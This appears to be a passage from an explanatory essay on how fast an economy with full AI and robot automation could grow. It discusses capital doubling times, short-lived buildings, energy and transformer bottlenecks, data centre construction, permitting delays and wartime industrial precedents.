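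Energy is a bigger problem for the 1.2-year figure. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, so the figure fits the first two doublings at best. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time before counting lags rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part of the series, objected that four hours of storage is far too little to supply power reliably, and Binder agreed. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

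### Getting there from today's economy

The United States does not have the industries it would need to grow this fast. It has many houses, shops and hospitals but few machine-tool factories. The second part of Binder's series estimates how long it would take to change this mix.

In a simplified version, investors put 13% of GDP each year into entirely new factories run by robots, about what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing together. The new factories reinvest everything they make, and the old economy carries on as before. Total output doubles in about five years. Cutting the investment to 0.1% of GDP only lengthens this to about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from the factories reinvesting their own output. This version answers the argument about buildings most directly, since it doesn't involve automating any old sites.

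But investors cannot buy machine tools that have not been made yet. Binder's fuller model therefore tracks 71 industries, holds consumption at today's level, and finds the fastest route to the growth mix. It measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything else needs energy and power stations require a lot of capital.

| Conditions | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after | Is eight times as large after |
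|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as now, no lags | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Plants run day and night, no lags | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

With realistic lags, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a low base.

The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* reports that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, and South Korea's capital stock by about 13.2% a year at its peak. At the Chinese rate, output doubles in a little over five years. Binder's first doubling, in four years, would therefore be only somewhat faster than growth a large country has already achieved with human workers, though China kept up that pace for only a few years. The next doubling, which Binder expects to take about two more years, would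 have no precedent at that scale.

Binder also found that converting or dismantling existing buildings and machines to speed up growth saves a few months at most, even if owners recover an unrealistically high share of the assets' value. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest, such as housing, is no use for making steel or electricity.

This seems to conflict with Davidson and Hadshar, who expect the early doublings to come faster because existing factories switch to making robots, and with Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year from converted car plants. Both can be right, because robots are a small part of what a fast-growing economy has to make. Converted car plants might supply the robots years earlier, but power stations would still take as long to build. If so, premise 4, that conversion is slow or costly, matters a good deal for the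 number of robots but has very little effect on how fast total output grows.

### Buildings made to last a few years

Today's production methods suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap finance. In the third part of the series, Binder considers how firms would build if workers were cheap and capital could double every year. A 30-year machine bought at the start of such a boom would still be running after thirty doublings, when the economy would be about 1.07 billion times larger. For nearly all of its working life, the machine would contribute a very small share of total output.

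Owners would stop paying for durability if interest rates rose high enough. The table compares the yearly cost of three hypothetical warehouses that do the same job. At 5% interest, the most durable one is the cheapest. At 60%, roughly what capital could earn by copying itself, the order reverses.

| Warehouse | Price | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 40 years | $100 million | $5.8 million | $60 million |
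| Lasts 10 years | $60 million | $7.6 million | $36 million |
| Lasts 3 years | $40 million | $14.4 million | $29 million |

On this view, owners partly choose how long a building stays in service, so BEA's 31-year service life for factories reflects the interest rates owners have faced as well as the strength of concrete and steel.

How much lighter and thinner designers could make capital is uncertain. Binder estimates how much faster such capital would wear out by assuming that today's designs are the cheapest possible at an interest rate of about 5%. Some parts, such as foundations, cannot get much lighter because they still have to carry the load. The AI model Claude estimated the limits for each type of asset without measurements. Under those limits, and with lags that AI has already shortened, the doubling time falls from about 12 months to about 10, and structures account for about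 half of this reduction. Disposable buildings would therefore shorten service lives far more than they would speed up growth.

Leaving out everything that exists only for human staff helps slightly more, and would by itself shorten the same 12 months to a little over 9. Offices are the largest item, followed by things like payroll services and drivers' cabs. With other changes, such as better management and methods that use more labour and less machinery, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

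Those labour-heavy methods are relevant to premise 1, that the most labour-saving automation needs a site designed for it. Binder calculates that the self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms kept replacing workers with expensive equipment. If robots are cheap and capital is scarce, an old-fashioned steel mill with fifty workers can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. In the earlier example where robots did all the work, a purpose-built warehouse was worth up to $20 million at a 10% capital charge, but it would be worth only about $3.3 million at 60%. A very fast-growing economy might build plain sheds, fill them with robots, and have little use for tall automated storage.

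In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's most extreme case of short-lived capital is solar power. A solar panel now lasts about 25 years and takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. Much of a panel's weight is there so that it survives decades outdoors, so Binder designed a system that only has to last one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, the system could double in 16 days at best. The design relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and Binder expects that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could hold back the rest of the economy.

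### What happens to the old buildings

Even a vast expansion of industry could leave most old buildings standing. In the simplified version with a growth rate of 0.6 a year, new sites match the output of the old ones after about five years and produce more than ten times as much four years later. If owners demolish 1.2% of old buildings a year, the rate that fits the Energy Department's figures for warehouses, about 90% would still be standing by then. The new buildings would be less than two years old on average.

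Rapid growth also weakens the case for replacing old sites. The new warehouse in the scrapping-rule example was worth building for up to $100 million. If the same money could earn 60% a year in a new steel mill, the warehouse would be worth building only if it cost about $17 million or less. Owners would keep using the old warehouse, or close it if prices fell too far, but would have little reason to rebuild it. Premise 3, that owners will not replace sites much earlier than usual, could therefore hold even in an economy where premise 6 fails completely.

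Binder's transition model holds consumption steady for years, so existing homes, shops and warehouses keep serving people while the extra output goes into machinery, metals and power stations. Someone living through the first doubling might see huge construction sites on the edge of town but no change at the supermarket.

### How *GATE* treats new investment

*GATE*, a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, starts with partial automation, and AI takes over more tasks as computing power grows. It treats all physical capital other than computing hardware as a single stock and doesn't distinguish buildings from equipment or old capital from new. Once AI can do a task, AI workers can do it with any of the existing capital. In effect, *GATE* assumes that premise 1 is false, so its forecasts cannot count as evidence against the argument about buildings.

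In *GATE*, new capital starts work immediately but costs more when the economy adds it quickly. If an economy spent an amount equal to its entire capital stock in one year, about 73% of the spending would become new capital and 27% would be lost to this extra cost. The paper's text puts the loss at around 70%, which does not match its equation. At a more ordinary pace, with spending at 10% of the stock, the loss is under 5%.

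The size of this penalty is a guess. Epoch AI set the main parameter at 1 year, while a study of the British economy from 1970 to 2000 found values from 1 to 3. At 3, the loss in the first example would be 45%. Estimates from normal times are weak evidence about an economy trying to double its capital in a year. *GATE* also applies the same 6.5% depreciation rate to concrete and conveyor belts, and does not distinguish physical from mental work. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring this distinction could matter a great deal, because AI has progressed more slowly on physical tasks.

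### Saving, demand and the last human tasks

Binder's fastest results need extraordinarily high saving. In the transition model with consumption held at today's level, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, compared with about 40% in China now. Binder accepts that no real economy would do this. If investment cannot exceed 30% of output, energy output takes 3.8 years to double without lags and 6.7 years with a one-year lag. With a 20% cap, close to the present American rate, doubling takes a little under six years without lags. High saving makes the first doubling quicker, but growth would be far above normal even without it.

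Later doublings depend more on saving. Binder writes in an August 2026 article that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. That figure appears to leave out lags and resource costs, since halving the growth rate behind the 1.2-year figure gives about 28 months. Binder expects competition to keep saving high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its output after two years. This argument is more persuasive for rival governments than for households, who might prefer bigger homes to a larger steel industry.

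One reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* doubted that people would want so much, asking "who is buying a car every other day?" Others replied that an arms race has no natural limit and that automated factories can keep building factories without consumers. The first reader thought these were special cases, not a normal extension of today's economy. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for the first three doublings, which is all the comparison with old buildings requires. What people want would also change as they got richer. Binder's model scales up today's purchases in fixed proportions, while the forum post on speed limits predicts that spending will shift towards goods such as elaborate hospitals and medical equipment, which depend more on design than on tonnage.

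The most important assumption is that machines can do everything from the start. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In an example from the *GATE* documentation, unlimited labour for a third of all tasks, with no change in the rest, raises the combined output of all tasks by a factor of only 2.25.

Binder replies that workers who lose their jobs to machines would move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That upper limit assumes everyone can learn the remaining task and live where the work is. If only a fifth of the displaced workers could, the limit would be a little under fivefold, which is still more than two doublings. Binder adds that industrial growth needs robots that can build, mine, machine and assemble, and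 does not depend on automating doctors or babysitters.

The remaining limit could also be a product, such as advanced chips. Another reader thought these might be hard to make in much larger numbers because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but had not studied the question in detail.

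A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analyses show that such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. The first part of the series argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, and allows that this may be right. How quickly firms can get land, permits and finished buildings also matters, and Binder's shortest doubling times assume that AI eliminates regulatory delay.

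## What still takes time when machines and labour are cheap

Three kinds of delay would remain even with cheap machines and labour. Physical delays come from the materials or the work itself. For example, robots could pour a factory floor at any hour for very little money, but ordinary concrete would still need about four weeks to reach its design strength. Queues for scarce parts last until suppliers expand. Institutional delays come from permits, lawsuits and votes, and cheap labour does least to shorten these.

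### The stages of a large project

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is a common example of how fast a factory can be built. The company agreed the project with the city in July 2018, bought the land that October and began construction in January 2019. Tesla said construction took 168 working days, or about eight months, once it had its permits. It delivered the first cars at the end of December. Its plant near Berlin took much longer. Tesla announced it in November 2019 and opened it in March 2022, having built most of it under provisional permits while officials dealt with objections. The pandemic explains some of the difference, but Tesla already knew how to build such a plant in under a year.

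The table gives rough times for a large industrial project in the United States or Europe, alongside a fast case. The longest waits are for electrical equipment and power. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the wait to connect a large new power source to the US grid at more than five years.

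| Stage | Usual time | Fast case | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Months to a year or more | Buy a closed factory | Institutional |
| Permits | One to several years | Under three months from land purchase to construction (Shanghai) | Institutional |
| Power | Over five years for a large new source on the grid | About eight months, with gas turbines near the site | Queue and institutional |
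| Design | Six months to a year | Copy an earlier plant | Skilled work, which AI could do |
| Construction | One to two years | 168 working days (Shanghai) | Physical |
| Equipment delivery | About two and a half years for a large transformer | Order before the project has a customer | Queue |
| Fitting out and testing | About five months for a data centre, often over a year for a car plant to reach full output | 19 days from first computer rack to first use | Physical, plus learning |

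Because the stages overlap, the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a firm needs 12 months for permits, 18 to build and 6 to fit out and test, and on the first day it orders a transformer that takes 29.5 months to arrive. The building is ready after 30 months and the site opens after 36. If robots halve the construction time, the building is ready after 21 months, but fitting out has to wait for the transformer, so the site opens only two weeks earlier. If the firm had a transformer in stock, the site would open after 27 months.

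Institutional delays can also grow while building methods improve. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey found that American chip plants took about 665 days from the start of construction to production in the 1990s and about 918 days in the 2010s. The greater complexity of newer plants accounts for some of the increase, but Taiwanese plants averaged about 650 days between 1990 and 2020.

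### The data centre boom

AI data centres are the largest building programme now under way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in them, including chips and networks, at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

Elon Musk's company xAI set a record for construction speed in 2024 when it converted an existing building in Memphis into its first large data centre, Colossus. Musk wrote that the project took 122 days from start to finish, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the company did this by reusing a closed Electrolux factory, while other large clusters took around 15 months. The supercomputing engineer Glenn K. Lockwood cites a statement by the chip maker Nvidia that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. This is evidence against premise 4, that converting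 existing sites is slow or costly, although a data centre needs less from a building's layout than a tall storage system does.

xAI's second site was much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing, beside an existing building, to the end of February 2025. The first chips were running by October on about 240 megawatts, and by June 2026 the site had 946. Epoch AI now puts it at 1,246 megawatts, more than any other known AI data centre. xAI got power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

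Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest US data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power, though some of those dates were still forecasts. Yet the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, because firms started bigger projects before they had finished the last ones. This means they have to guess demand years ahead, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that longer waits will make investment grow more slowly.

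Data centre owners have good reason to pay more to finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion, and the rest of the site another $14 billion. If chips lose their value over three years, a gigawatt of servers waiting for an unfinished building loses more than $800 million in value a month. Power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, according to a calculation by Dwarkesh Podcast, so an owner could pay double for turbines that arrived sooner.

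Suppliers are harder to persuade to expand. A turbine factory has to earn back its cost over decades. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded to meet a surge in electricity demand that then collapsed, which nearly bankrupted some of them. The long life of factories can therefore slow growth, because an owner who fears a slump won't build one. None of the six premises covers this. A buyer could remove the problem by paying the whole cost within a few years, but the factory would still take time to build.

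Workers are scarce too. Over 5,000 people are building 1.2 gigawatts of capacity at the data centre in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would require about 417,000 workers, and the United States has 800,000 electricians. Capable robots would ease this shortage more than any other, but they would do little about local opposition. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition alongside shortages as a threat even to projects backed by big technology companies.

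The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the November 2026 midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). That is about nine times the power that the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data can draw today. Developers often announce more than they build, so much of this capacity might never have been built anyway.

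### Why cheaper machines have not made cheaper sites

Between 1970 and 2020, the price of US equipment fell 70% after adjusting for general inflation, while the price of structures rose 81%. Choi and Lee (2026) found in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* that computers and communications equipment caused most of the fall. General industrial machinery cost 6% more in 2020 than in 1970, factory buildings 74% more, and warehouses 87% more.

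Suppose an automated site cost $100 million in 1970, half for the building and half for the equipment. At average prices for buildings and equipment, the same site would have cost about $106 million in 2020, with $15 million for the equipment and the rest for the building. Free equipment would have cut that cost by only a seventh. At the prices of industrial machinery and warehouses, the site would have cost about $147 million. Falling machine prices therefore lead to less automation than they seem to, at least where the machines need a new building.

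Choi and Lee estimate that more expensive structures have taken half a percentage point a year off US growth in output per person since 1970, while cheaper equipment has added 1.3 points. Statisticians may have missed some improvements in building quality, and correcting for this could halve the estimated loss.

About half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 came from falling productivity. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker fell by 40% between 1970 and 2020, while it doubled in the economy as a whole. Robots that can build might reverse this decline, but they would not change land-use rules, which became stricter over the same period. These rules keep projects small and give builders less reason to invest in new methods.

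When structures are expensive, firms can also buy more equipment instead. In Choi and Lee's comparison of countries, a 1% higher price of structures went with 0.63% less investment in structures and 0.26% more in equipment. This is consistent with firms putting more machines into buildings they already had, although the data do not show where the machines went.

### Weak links

Construction may be one of the weak links that hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

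(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 1 or above, the gain would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means that tasks replace each other poorly.

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Making all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, infinitely productive would raise it by less than 20%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all wages. If physical work earns the other half, perfect robots that did all of it would also raise output by less than 20%, by the same formula. Infinite automation of 95% of all tasks would raise output by a factor of about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%, which Jones and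 Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

The results of their simulations of the whole economy depend mostly on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the average rate for private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the slower case, the results look the same for 75 years whether people remain essential for 3% of tasks or for none.

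The numbers are less certain than the logic. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines took over each year. If the true share was half as large, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their formula, replaced workers also stay idle, whereas Binder expects them to move to the remaining tasks. The model has only one stock of capital, so it cannot be used to test whether buildings are a weak link.

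### How long people will be needed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue more broadly for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because people, firms and institutions have to change how they work. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to learn from real use. A self-driving car company, for example, needs more driving to make its cars safer, but can expand the driving only once it has evidence that they are safe enough.

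This argument fits a robot working among people in an old warehouse better than one in a new, unstaffed factory. A new plant has no staff to retrain or habits to change, and a failure there mostly costs its owner money. But it still needs permits and customers. Expectations of slow deployment also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart.

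Timothy B. Lee's doubts come from watching robots that already worked. His debate with Ajeya Cotra covers the small delivery robots that Starship runs on pavements. Lee had expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still uncommon. He blamed repairs, the human help the robots needed and thin profits, rather than a missing hardware breakthrough.

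Lee also thinks that much industrial skill has never been written down. If every chip worker vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he suspects it could take decades to restart the plants. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on such skills because it is profitable, and that very capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee added that the jobs left for people are scattered, since someone has to be on site at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space to reach a cable. He therefore thought that an AI-run economy would need far more people than the thousands Cotra thought might be enough.

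Their disagreement matters less for growth than it seems. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of a typical physical job. If that happened everywhere, output could grow at least 20-fold, as in Binder's example, without Cotra's milestone being reached.

### Rivals, zones and wartime factories

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), AI will speed up growth, but output is unlikely to rise by 30% a year for long. The essay argues that today's institutions could not handle such growth, so anyone who forecasts it is also forecasting large violations of property rights and a change of regime.

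One reply is that governments change their rules when a rival might get ahead. A mild version of this already exists within the United States, where companies favour states like Texas that have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The stakes are higher between countries. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its output has been growing more than ten times as fast.

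A government can also loosen the rules in one place. Tesla's Shanghai plant is in Lingang, an area that China added to the city's free-trade zone in 2019. Shenzhen became a special economic zone in 1980, and its economy grew by about 21% a year for four decades, by official figures. Millions of workers moved there from the rest of China, a migration that robots would make unnecessary. But many zones in other countries have done much worse, so lighter rules are probably not enough without investors, suppliers and good transport.

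The Second World War is the strongest evidence that a rich country can expand industrial production quickly. Chrysler broke ground on a tank plant near Detroit in September 1940 and presented its first tank the following April. American factories made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output about every 15 months. The economic historian Robert Gordon reports that the country's stock of machine tools doubled between 1940 and 1945, almost entirely at the government's expense. Real GDP grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943.

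Building a factory often took less time than bringing it to full production. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in April 1941 and finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942, but the plant did not reach its peak of about one bomber an hour until 1944. During those years Ford had to find and house workers, fix its tools and keep up with design changes. Robots would not need housing, but somebody would still have to learn how to run the first plant of a new kind.

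The war is an imperfect guide in other ways. The country began with millions of unemployed people and idle factories, and the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942. The economic historian Alexander Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell between 1941 and 1945, as firms switched to products they had little experience making. Wartime speed also depended on emergency powers, which partly supports the essay's point about institutions.

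### Delays that postpone growth and delays that limit it

A one-time delay postpones growth but does not slow it afterwards. If a government takes five years to approve the first large robot-run industrial zone, and the zone's output then doubles every two years, every later milestone arrives five years late. The first shortage of transformers has a similar effect if manufacturers then keep up with demand.

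A delay limits the growth rate when it recurs in every round of building and each round needs the output of the one before. Suppose each set of factories takes two years to build and produces enough to build a next set three times as large. Capacity can then at most triple every two years, even if the robots inside work instantly.

Data centres have avoided this limit because they are still a small part of the economy, so their builders can buy steel from mills that already exist. The largest site has doubled every ten months even though projects take a year or two, but this is weak evidence about how fast all of industry could grow. As data centre construction expands, it has to wait for new turbine and transformer factories, and its growth depends more on how long those take to build.

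Permits can delay growth or limit its rate. An agency that takes three years over each application but can handle any number at once only delays growth. If it can approve only 100 new sites a year, the number of sites can grow by 10% in a year when the country has 1,000, but by only 5% once it has 2,000. AI could help officials read applications faster, but they might still approve the same number if voters want few factories nearby.

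Very little research has tried to sort real projects in this way. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) identifies only one public attempt to estimate how quickly abundant AI workers could build a specific technology, Binder's design for solar power. A similar study of an ordinary factory, including the waits for its transformer and permit, would be more informative about the next ten years.
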